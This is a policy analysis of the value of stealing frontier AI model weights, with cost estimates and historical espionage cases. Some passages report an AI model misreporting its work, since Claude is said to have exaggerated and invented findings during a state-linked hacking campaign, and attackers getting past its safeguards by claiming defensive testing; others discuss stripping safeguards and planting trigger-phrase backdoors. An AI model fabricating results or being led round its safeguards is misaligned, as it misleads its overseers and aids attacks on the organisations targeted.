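| What the follower steals | Months saved at constant pace | Months saved if the leader doubles its pace |
|---|---|---|
| A model released in month 0, on release day | 7 | 7 |
| A model released in month 6, on release day | 7 | 13 |
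| A model released in month 12, on release day | 7 | 19 |
| A model due for release in month 12, stolen in month 6 | 13 | 25 |

Each stolen model now falls behind the leader twice as fast. Even so, theft saves the thief more time than before, because the thief would need much longer to match the stolen model on its own.

Published estimates of the lag would be slow to show this, because they measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In this example, the measured lag is still seven months in month 6 and has risen to only nine and a half by month 12, when stealing a model on its release day would save 19 months.

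Frontier progress seems to have sped up in 2026. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, a gain of about one point a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, a gain of more than two points a month since April. The comparison is rough because Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results arrive. Chinese developers may have sped up as well, given how well Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Whether the leader can pull away probably depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and on whether the follower gets the same help.

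### Whether fast ageing makes theft pointless

A government that expects to have an equivalent model within seven months could wait instead of stealing one. This is a good argument against theft when the intended use doesn't require a lead, and it applies even to states with no AI industry of their own, because they can download an open-weight model.

Falling behind matters less if the state can steal again. A state that took the newest model every six months would be about three months behind on average instead of seven. RAND estimates that leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 sizeable operations a year, so they probably have the capacity to try. An intruder who stays inside a developer's network might not even need a new operation for each model. But repeated theft raises the risk of punishment. If each theft carried an independent 30% chance of punishment, as in the earlier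 example, the chance of at least one punishment would be 51% after two thefts and 76% after four. A developer that discovered a theft might also close the route the thief was using.

If a model with decisive capability appears, the leader may gain a lasting advantage in the seven months before a follower can match it. Stealing that model could prevent this, but a copy of the previous model might be of little use by then. Since the thief can't know in advance which model will be decisive, it has a reason to try to steal every new one.

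No model released so far has clearly had this effect. Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, yet within a month GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in two out of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place on the ECI, and Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. If rivals keep matching each other this quickly, a few months' lead is unlikely to be decisive. That record might not reassure a government that expects AI to start improving itself rapidly.

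### Unreleased models and other gaps in the evidence

The ECI covers only models with enough public test results. Leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models, but a spy inside a developer's network can take an unreleased model as easily as a released one. The published lags therefore probably understate what the best-placed thief could gain. They understate it more the longer the leader keeps finished models to itself, and less if the follower also has unreleased models.

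The hacking tests also have limits. The 32-step network has no human defenders, and its designers built in a route for the attacker to find. CAISI and AISI based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark, so that estimate is less certain than their estimates for other models. Benchmark scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a state could afford to run.

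The measured lag also reflects any past copying. If Chinese developers have caught up partly through distillation, their models would be further behind without it. Blocking distillation could then widen the lag and make stealing weights more valuable.

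## Cost estimates: what a state could do with stolen weights

Stolen weights are most valuable to a state that has plenty of chips and good AI researchers and steals a model its developer hasn't released. In most other cases theft adds little, because a state can get something nearly as good by training its own model, downloading an open-weight one or distilling a rival's.

Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists what an attacker might do with a stolen frontier model: sell access to it, learn how its developer builds models, remove its safeguards, sell the files to another government, or use an unreleased model to speed up AI research. Banerjee, who wrote the post in about an hour, doubts that several of these would be worthwhile, and most of those doubts are sound.

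### How many copies a thief could run

The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of what running one involves. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At half a byte per weight, the files take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. The model also needs working memory for every conversation, and Moonshot advises running it on 64 or more accelerators (chips built for AI). Renting 64 chips would cost about $1.1 million a year, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour.

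One installation of that size can run many agents at once, each a copy of the model working on its own task. The estimates below assume that the stolen model is as big as Kimi K3, that each agent produces 50 tokens a second, and that each chip produces between 50 and 500 tokens a second in total. That last range is a guess, since the true figure depends on the type of chip, the software and how much text each agent has to keep in memory.

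| Chips | Installations of 64 chips | Agents running at once | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 to 640 | $1.1 million |
| 6,400 | 100 | 6,400 to 64,000 | $112 million |
| 100,000 | about 1,560 | 100,000 to 1 million | $1.75 billion |

Few governments could spare 100,000 chips. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which estimated that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14%. Woodward and Rogoyski, using an index from April 2026, put the two countries' combined share at about 90%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. Chinese developers can probably use more than 14%, because they also rent chips abroad and, according to US officials, smuggle in restricted ones.

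Running a stolen model also takes chips that could be used for something else. In June 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported estimates that the world's capacity to generate tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold.

### Ord's argument that running costs make weights less valuable

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argued that securing weights would matter less if developers stopped scaling up training and instead spent far more on inference (running the finished model). If training compute stayed near GPT-4's level while the compute used for each task grew a hundredfold, a thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-class model. Ord estimated that this cost was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, GPT-4's $78 million training bill would shrink to about $1.2 million in three years. The thief would still have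 to pay for inference, which at commercial scale would cost much more than the theft saved. It could also run only a hundredth as many copies, so the million agents in the table would become 10,000.

The assumption about training has not held. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that staying at the frontier costs 2 to 3.5 times as much each year as the year before. The weights also reflect improvements from better methods, so a thief benefits from them without paying for the research.

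Ord also considered what happens if developers spend the extra inference during training. A developer can run a model at length on a problem, train a new model to reach the same answer directly, then repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It searched through thousands of possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network first proposed, then trained the network to predict those moves. Weights made this way store the results of an enormous amount of computing, so stealing them would save a great deal.

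Ord's point about running costs has held up better. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Giving 1,000 researchers that much help would cost $8.4 billion a year at the same prices. But a state may not need to run its model on nearly that scale. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had models attack a simulated company network, a full attempt cost about £65. An intelligence agency could easily afford thousands of such attempts. Ord's argument is therefore strong if a state wants to sell a stolen model or use it across a whole research industry, but weak if it wants the model for a few valuable operations.

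### What the weights leave out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide a developer's know-how into methods for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it well. Only some of this know-how shows in the weights, which also don't contain the training data. Someone with the weights can use the model immediately, while someone with the know-how can build better models for years if they also have the chips, data and engineers. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers they prefer. A spy who had learned this technique before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model their country trained afterwards.

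A thief would be limited immediately by a lack of know-how about running the model. The developer has software for compressing the model, spreading it across chips and letting it use tools over a long task. The thief's engineers would have to write their own, and their first results would probably be near the bottom of the ranges in the table.

Banerjee names a possible exception. If a developer has trained a model on its own internal documents, a thief might get trade secrets out of it by asking. Developers don't say whether they have trained their internal models this way. Banerjee's other observation seems more important: a spy who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets as well.

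### Speeding up AI research

Speeding up research could be the most valuable use of stolen weights, because the results remain after the stolen model is outdated. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent about 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

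The doubling is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if the comparison includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much. METR also understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows that Anthropic thinks a competitor could learn a lot from information other than weights. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

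OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) uses a narrower measure, the share of tasks handed over by researchers that its agents finished without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimates that this share was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the complicated code that serves models to users. Researchers presumably hand over tasks they think an agent can manage, so agents could probably do a smaller share of all research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, adds that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A state that stole the weights would need its own people to make those decisions.

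The state would also need a lot of chips. In September, OpenAI's research staff ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) rightly points out that this ratio measures running time rather than discoveries, but running time determines how many chips are needed. To match the ratio for 5,000 researchers, the state would have to run 15,500 agents during working hours, which would take between 1,550 and 15,500 chips on the earlier assumptions. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measured use by its price. If running time also doubled every month for three months, the state would need between 12,400 and 124,000 chips.

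Those chips might otherwise run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to give its faster researchers more compute for experiments, and that counting this extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. A state that stole the weights would get the AI but not the extra compute. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much faster the state's research would go, depending on how many of its research chips it diverts to running the stolen model.

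| Effect on research labour | No chips diverted | 20% diverted | 50% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 1.46 times as fast | 1.32 | 1.07 |
| Multiplies it by five | 2.42 times as fast | 2.19 | 1.77 |

The table overstates the gain because it compares the stolen model with having no AI help at all. Suppose the thief's own models already multiply its research labour by 1.5, and the stolen model would multiply it by 2 with the same number of chips. The theft would then speed up progress by only 17%, or about two extra months a year. If the country's developers spent $20 billion a year on research (an invented figure) and its government valued progress at what it cost, the stolen model would be worth about $3.4 billion a year. That is less than the ordinary value of $8.7 billion in the earlier deterrence example, so a severe but realistic penalty might outweigh it. If the stolen model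 instead multiplied labour by 5, progress would be nearly twice as fast as with the thief's own models, and a government that believed it was in a race might accept almost any penalty for that gain.

### Hacking, spying and military work

For hacking, a state needs target lists, servers to attack from, software that lets the model use hacking tools, and people to check its work, but it doesn't necessarily need the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used a commercial version of Claude against about thirty organisations. The hackers told Claude it was doing defensive testing, and it carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude also exaggerated some of its findings and made up others.

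Anthropic could see that campaign because it was running the model. If the attackers had used stolen weights, no outsider would have been watching or able to cut off their access. Open-weight models offer the same privacy for free, but the best ones have been noticeably weaker than frontier closed models at building attacks on well-defended software. A stolen model would help attackers most against those targets, and using it this way would take few chips.

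Military and intelligence agencies want a model that runs on their own closed networks and doesn't refuse orders. A thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards with further training, as Banerjee says, but anyone can do the same to an open-weight model. Further training may not even be necessary. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in government tests. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The expensive parts of such projects are likely to be the secret data, the testing and the connections to existing equipment, which stolen weights would not provide.

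An army would also have reason to distrust a stolen model, because a developer that plants a secret phrase to identify stolen copies could hide other things in the model too. The army can ask the developers of a domestic model whether it contains anything hidden.

### Training another model

A state with the weights could train its own model on the stolen model's outputs, a technique called distillation. It would still need a base model and the compute to train it. Distillers without the weights must use the developer's service, where they see only the text the developer chooses to return and risk losing their accounts. The state would see the model's full reasoning and the probability it assigned to every possible next token, which would give the new model more information to learn from.

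Using the stolen model to train a smaller student model would also take little compute. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange were 2,000 tokens long, a single 64-chip installation could generate the same amount in 12 to 116 days. The thief could then use the student for everyday work, which partly answers Ord's objection about running costs. The student would also be harder to trace than the original. Just Security notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much existing distillation campaigns have gained, so it is unclear how much better this student would be than one trained by ordinary distillation.

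### Selling it

Banerjee argues that a country like Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. This is convincing and mostly applies to China too. China has more chips, but its companies already give away models that are only months behind the frontier, so customers wouldn't pay much extra for a stolen one. Selling access publicly would also make the theft easier to detect.

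Selling the files privately to another government is more plausible. Banerjee thinks a buyer might pay more than $100 million but doubts that the weights are worth that much. The buyer would need its own chips, and countries other than the United States and China share about a tenth of the world's supply. Buyers may have become keener in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Nobody can switch off a stolen copy, but that is also true of free open-weight models, so the price would depend on how much better the stolen model was.

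### Why an unreleased model is worth more

Once a developer releases a model, other countries have several ways to come close to matching it. For example, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that DeepSeek placed its own V4 three to six months behind the leading models. Most of these methods work less well, or not at all, while the developer keeps a model to itself.

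| Substitute for theft | If the model is on sale | If the developer hasn't released it |
|---|---|---|
| Renting access | Immediate, but the developer can monitor users and cut them off | Unavailable |
| Distillation | Copies some of its abilities | Has to wait for release |
| Downloading an open-weight model | About four months behind | Further behind the longer the developer waits |
| Training a model at home | Perhaps three to six months behind | Further behind the longer the developer waits |

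An unreleased model can also be much better than anything the public has seen. An analysis of Anthropic's own index scores, *over eight months of progress in two*, estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not make generally available, scored about eight points above a model from two months earlier. Gains of that size had previously taken about six months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the acceleration METR found is clear only if Anthropic's internal models are included. From the public models alone, one could argue that the pace changed only in a single jump at Mythos. A foreign government that saw only public scores might not know how far behind it was.

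The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 illustrate how useful such a model might be outside the benchmarks. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

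The companies haven't named the affected algorithms or published their methods, so the public can't judge how useful the weaknesses would be to a spy. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) quotes a US National Security Agency notice that called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". If an attack is practical, an intelligence service could use it on every target that hasn't yet switched to other algorithms, and on old messages that it recorded but couldn't read. Those messages would remain readable after everyone had switched and better models had come out, so estimates based on capability lag would not include that value.

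A state that stole the right model might still not find the same weaknesses. It would need skilled cryptographers and perhaps a great deal of compute, and neither company has said how many cryptographers or how much compute its discovery took. Other countries might also find the weaknesses with their own models, particularly now that they know there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The findings may need stronger protection than the models, because a short document could describe an attack, and a spy who stole that document wouldn't need to run the model.

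## Historical studies: what states gained from stealing technology

Between 1970 and 1989 East Germany ran a very large industrial espionage programme, which probably made its factories more productive. Spies also helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, perhaps a year or two sooner than it could have without them. Neither state seems to have suffered much for the theft, partly because its rivals were already restricting trade with it.

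### East Germany's stolen industrial secrets

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept a database called SIRA of the technical reports its informants sent from the West. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this database to estimate that, without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

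Glitz and Meyersson (2017) explain the method in detail in an earlier draft with the same title. SIRA lists 189,725 items, each with an arrival date, an informant's code name and keywords. They matched the 2,000 most common keywords to industries and so placed 151,627 items in at least one of 16 sectors. About 100,000 concerned computers and electronics.

For each sector they then estimated total factor productivity, which is how much output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. The gap is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. Their main equation is roughly

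change in gap = −b·(reports ÷ output) + c·(patent gap) − θ·(current gap) + sector and year effects

The change covers the next three years and the reports cover the previous three. The patent gap is a proxy for each side's own research. The sector effects remove lasting differences between industries, and the year effects remove shocks that hit every industry at once. In the draft, b was 0.049, so an extra 1.4 reports per million euros of output, a typical difference between sectors and years, cut the ratio of West to East German productivity by about 7%.

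This could be a coincidence if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson tested for that using cases where productive informants stopped reporting, often presumably because they had retired or changed jobs. With this method, the estimated effect of espionage was more than twice as large. They also found that the reports didn't predict faster productivity growth in 18 other developed countries, which had no access to them. These are good checks, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. Over five-year periods, the estimate was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The headline figure also grew between versions, from about 6% in the first draft to 9.5% in a later one, summarised in the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, and then to 13.3% in print.

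Espionage helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, each report had about six times the effect it had in the third quarter. In the quarter with the largest gap, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. East German engineers presumably already needed to know a good deal to use what the spies sent. In computers and electronics, the most heavily targeted sector, West Germany's productivity advantage grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989. The draft estimates that it would have reached 562% without espionage.

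Most of the Stasi's reports were probably useless. It gave its top grade to only 2.8% of those it graded, and these had by far the largest estimated effect. Oddly, low-graded reports also seemed to help, while average ones did not, so either the graders were poor judges or the data can't support such fine distinctions.

Spying also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. The same 1.4 extra reports per million euros of output was associated with a fall in later patent applications of about half the East German average. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, because a firm that copies a foreign product may do a lot of engineering that it can't patent. Meyersson still concludes, in remarks quoted by OODA Loop, that espionage is a way to keep up but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

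The historian Macrakis is more critical. In *Seduced by Secrets*, she argues that the Stasi was good at collecting secrets but East Germany was bad at using them, and that the spies became absorbed in spying for its own sake. *The Seductions of Snooping* (Gudrais, 2008) reports Macrakis's view that the country would have done better to invest in innovation. Her account and the statistical study conflict less than they seem to, because the study tests whether East Germany would have been further behind without the stolen reports, while Macrakis considers whether they helped it overtake the West. Neither can establish how well East Germany would have done if it had spent the previous forty years building a better research system.

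### What would have deterred East Germany

The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) estimates East Germany's total return from industrial espionage at roughly 10 billion euros a year. If the chance of punishment were 0.3, as in the earlier invented example, the threatened penalty would have had to exceed 33 billion euros a year to deter the theft, or about 45% of East Germany's industrial output in 1988.

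The West had little advanced technology left to withhold as punishment, because the United States and its allies had restricted its sale to communist countries since the start of the Cold War, through a committee known as CoCom. West Germany also didn't respond to spying by cutting other ties. In 1979 the Stasi officer Werner Stiller defected and helped expose the Stasi's network of technical spies, but in 1983 the West German government guaranteed a bank loan of 1 billion marks to East Germany.

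According to Glitz and Meyersson, East Germany relied more on espionage as the embargo tightened. A penalty that restricts trade might therefore make the next theft more attractive. Their evidence is mixed, though, because the espionage reports were no more useful in sectors where East Germany imported especially little compared with the West.

More recent spying may have benefited the thief less. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) examines 164 publicly known cases against US firms, 79% of them attributed to China. Five years after losing secrets, firms had about 40% less revenue than they would otherwise have had. US exports in the targeted industries fell by 60% over a decade, yet China's exports showed no net gain. The finding about China is shaky because Chinese exports rose in industries where spying had failed. Export figures also don't measure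 any military benefit, and the data exclude undiscovered thefts. If the pattern is right, the victim can lose much more than the thief gains, so the victim would have a stronger reason to punish and a smaller penalty could deter the thief.

### How much time spies saved the Soviet bomb project

Soviet agents in the wartime American bomb project supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1949, four years and one month after the first American test.

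David Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb project, thought espionage had saved it "months or even years" (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). In *Stalin and the Bomb*, he judged that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. A US congressional committee estimated in 1951 that spies had saved the project at least 18 months. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, gives historians' estimate as one to two years.

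The estimates differ because nobody can observe how the project would have gone without spies, and because the people who took part had reputations to defend. After the Soviet Union collapsed, intelligence veterans claimed much of the credit for the bomb, and physicists disputed the claim. American forecasts are also a poor guide to how long the Soviets would have needed without espionage, because many Western officials underestimated Soviet science. Weeks before the test, the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, which would imply that espionage saved nearly four years.

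The most important disagreement is over what was delaying the Soviet bomb project. A bomb design saves little time without plutonium, and the Soviet Union itself had to find and purify uranium, build reactors and extract the plutonium.

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear chain reaction | December 1942 | December 1946 | 48 |
| First large plutonium-producing reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 | 45 |
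| First bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 |
| First test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 36 |

The United States and the Soviet Union each took about 32 months to get from a first chain reaction to a bomb. Stolen information helped the Soviets avoid dead ends, but they didn't complete that stage any faster than the Americans had. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, wrote that it let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". He also reportedly thought that about 100 tons of uranium captured in Germany had saved a year, which is close to some estimates of the time saved by spying.

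The hydrogen bomb is evidence that a country that copies technology can also develop its own. Soviet physicists worked out the two-stage design largely for themselves, and the Soviet lag behind the United States shrank.

### The spies' punishment and the state's

Britain sentenced the physicist Klaus Fuchs, the most valuable of the known spies, to 14 years in prison, and he served nine. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953. It never charged Theodore Hall, who had passed on secrets of the bomb's design as a teenager. Some of the best evidence came from Soviet telegrams that American codebreakers had deciphered, and Pruitt explains that the government couldn't use the telegrams in court while the codebreaking was secret. Historians identified a fourth spy at the American project, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in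 U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019).

It is hard to find any penalty the Soviet Union itself bore for the theft. CoCom began work in January 1950, just before Fuchs's arrest, and the United States had been tightening its own export controls since 1948. Both were responses to the wider Cold War. President Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb did harm the Soviet Union, but it was mainly a reaction to the Soviet test, and he would probably have made the same decision if the Soviets had built their bomb without spies.

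Fuchs confessed five months after the Soviet test, so even a harsh penalty would have come too late to prevent the gain. It is also hard to think of a threat that would have changed Stalin's mind in 1945, when only the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city. The Soviet leadership was already willing to spend enormous sums and use prison labour to end that monopoly. This is the closest historical parallel to a government that believes it is racing toward a decisive capability, though it is only one case, under a leader who tolerated extraordinary expense and suffering.

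### Whether copying IBM locked the Soviet bloc into following

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. At the end of the decade the Soviet Union and several allies agreed to build the Unified System, their own family of computers compatible with IBM's. They wanted to use the huge stock of software already written for IBM's machines. Soviet computers had little software, and programs written for one model often wouldn't run on another.

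The Soviet bloc's first Unified System machines, copied from IBM's System/360, appeared around 1972, about seven years after IBM began delivering the original. By then IBM was selling its successor, System/370, which the bloc copied in the late 1970s. East Germany made some of the bloc's better machines. According to Glitz and Meyersson's draft, East German engineers had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers by 1970, and by 1973 the firm Robotron was producing 80 to 100 computers a year.

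Critics argue that the decision trapped the bloc, because once factories, programmers and customers depended on IBM's design, each new Soviet machine had to wait for IBM's next one, and Soviet designers with original ideas lost funding and staff. The long delay fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that Soviet factories couldn't make reliable components in large numbers and would have fallen behind with any design. Historians can't separate the two explanations, because nobody ran the alternative programme on the same scale.

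Japan's Fujitsu and Hitachi also built IBM-compatible computers, and they became serious competitors to IBM, so compatibility alone doesn't keep a country behind. Japan had strong electronics firms, demanding customers and access to world markets, and Macrakis describes it as far better than East Germany at turning secrets into products.

East Germany's attempt to make a one-megabit memory chip shows the manufacturing problem more directly. In November 1986 the head of the Carl Zeiss company in Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples, and agents delivered both in 1988. East Germany then had the design but could make very few working chips.

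A government that steals a model is less likely to get stuck with it, because changing the model behind a piece of software is usually much easier than replacing a country's mainframes. A more serious risk is that engineers who adapt stolen models have less time to develop new ones. But a state could avoid much of this by using the stolen model to help its own researchers, as the Soviet Union did with the American bomb design.

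### The Farewell affair and the risk of doctored technology

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB's technology branch, began passing documents to French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. He supplied about 4,000, including lists of the Western technology the KGB wanted and the names of officers collecting it. France shared the documents with the United States. In 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet officials, a penalty that at least made further theft harder.

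Gus Weiss, who worked on the US National Security Council staff, later described a second response in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996). The Americans knew what technology the KGB was trying to acquire, so they arranged for it to obtain faulty versions. Weiss wrote that doctored chips got into Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines into a gas pipeline. Thomas Reed, a former colleague, went much further in a 2004 memoir, claiming that sabotaged control software had caused an enormous pipeline explosion in Siberia in 1982.

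The explosion may never have happened. A retired KGB officer from the region said that the only explosion he knew of that year was small and caused by poor construction. No public Soviet or American record confirms Reed's story, and Reed relied on Weiss, so the two accounts are not independent. The documents and the expulsions are well established, and a sabotage programme is plausible, but participants' memoirs can't establish how much damage it did.

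A state that steals technology can lose time checking it because it suspects a trick, even if nobody has tampered with anything. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, suspected that the intelligence on the American bomb might be a trick, and Soviet physicists repeated many of the American calculations and measurements.

A thief can test stolen weights within hours, far more quickly than a bomb design or a turbine. Ordinary tests would reveal a bad model, but they might miss one that misbehaves only when its input contains a particular phrase. The thief could limit the danger by keeping the model off important systems and using it for work that people can check, such as finding software flaws. The defender can't put a serious flaw in the model it sells without endangering its own customers, so it would have to plant a separate, doctored copy and hope that the spies take that one.

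### How stolen weights differ from stolen designs

If espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, it cut the time needed to build a bomb by between a fifth and a third. Stealing a new model's weights could eliminate the thief's entire lag behind the developer in one operation, because the weights are the finished product. A state with suitable chips and software could use them within days, whereas East German firms needed time to turn a report into better production.

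The advantage from a stolen model would also disappear much sooner. The 1949 bomb could still destroy cities years after better designs existed, while a frontier model can lose its lead in months. Investigators took more than four years to identify Fuchs after his most important reports. If they took that long to identify a state that stole a model, it would have had nearly all the benefit before facing any penalty, and punishment would deter it only if it cared about losses several years away.

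A state needs chips to use stolen model weights, much as the Soviet project needed uranium and plutonium. Limiting its chip supply in advance makes theft less valuable even if it goes undetected, but also leaves less to take away as punishment afterwards.

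## Case records: how technology theft has been punished

In three of the best-known US cases since 2014, the punishment fell on individuals and companies, and most of it came years after the theft. The most damaging penalty was an export ban that stopped a Chinese memory-chip maker just before it could start mass production. The clearest sign of a government changing its behaviour came after the United States threatened sanctions that it never imposed.

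### The five officers and the 2015 understanding

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced charges against five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the Chinese military in Shanghai. The indictment accused them of breaking into five companies and a trade union between 2006 and 2014. In 2010 one officer took technical specifications for pipes from the nuclear firm Westinghouse, which was building power plants in China at the time. The hackers also took files on costs and production from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, along with its lawyers' messages about a trade case against Chinese competitors.

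Fifteen months earlier, the US security company Mandiant had published a report tracing break-ins at 141 organisations to the unit. The indictment added the names of individual officers, their online nicknames and the accounts they used. No court tested this evidence, because China didn't hand the officers over. The charges probably had little effect on them beyond keeping them out of countries that might extradite them. China called the allegations fabricated and pulled out of a joint working group on cyber security.

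The United States then threatened economic sanctions, a more expensive punishment. In April 2015 President Obama signed an executive order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of hackers who stole trade secrets and of companies that knowingly used the stolen secrets. At the end of August, a few weeks before President Xi Jinping's planned state visit to Washington, the Washington Post reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. China sent a senior security official to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The United States did not impose the sanctions.

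The understanding did not prohibit spying for national security, which both countries continued. A government that stole model weights for its own intelligence agencies could therefore argue that it had kept the promise.

In June 2016 the security company FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, reported on 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Active intrusions had fallen from around 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents' announcement, so the understanding can't have started it. The May 2014 indictment could have started it.

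Xi was also changing the Chinese military for his own reasons. His anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for military hackers to sell their services on the side. At the end of 2015 he moved the military's hacking units into a new Strategic Support Force, and much of the commercial spying seems to have passed to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful. FireEye thought that these reforms, public exposure and US pressure had all contributed, and it described the remaining hacking as more focused. But FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, so better concealment would also have looked like a decline.

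Fewer break-ins don't necessarily mean less theft. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two hackers with ties to China's Ministry of State Security over a campaign against firms that manage other companies' computer systems. One break-in at such a firm can give hackers access to the networks of dozens of clients.

By then US officials had concluded that China was breaking the understanding. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said so in November 2018, and the US Trade Representative reported the same month that Chinese hacking for commercial secrets was continuing. The security company CrowdStrike doubted that the hacking had ever stopped. It had reported attempted intrusions at US technology and drug companies from the day after the understanding was announced. US tariffs imposed in 2018, partly over intellectual property, also left China with less to lose by breaking the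 understanding.

On the most favourable plausible reading, the indictment and the threat of sanctions together reduced commercial hacking for two or three years. A pause that long would be very valuable to an AI developer because it would cover several generations of models. But China gave up very little to avoid sanctions, since it could keep spying for military and political purposes. A state that thinks it is racing toward decisive capability would give up much more by not stealing model weights.

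### Fujian Jinhua and Micron's memory chips

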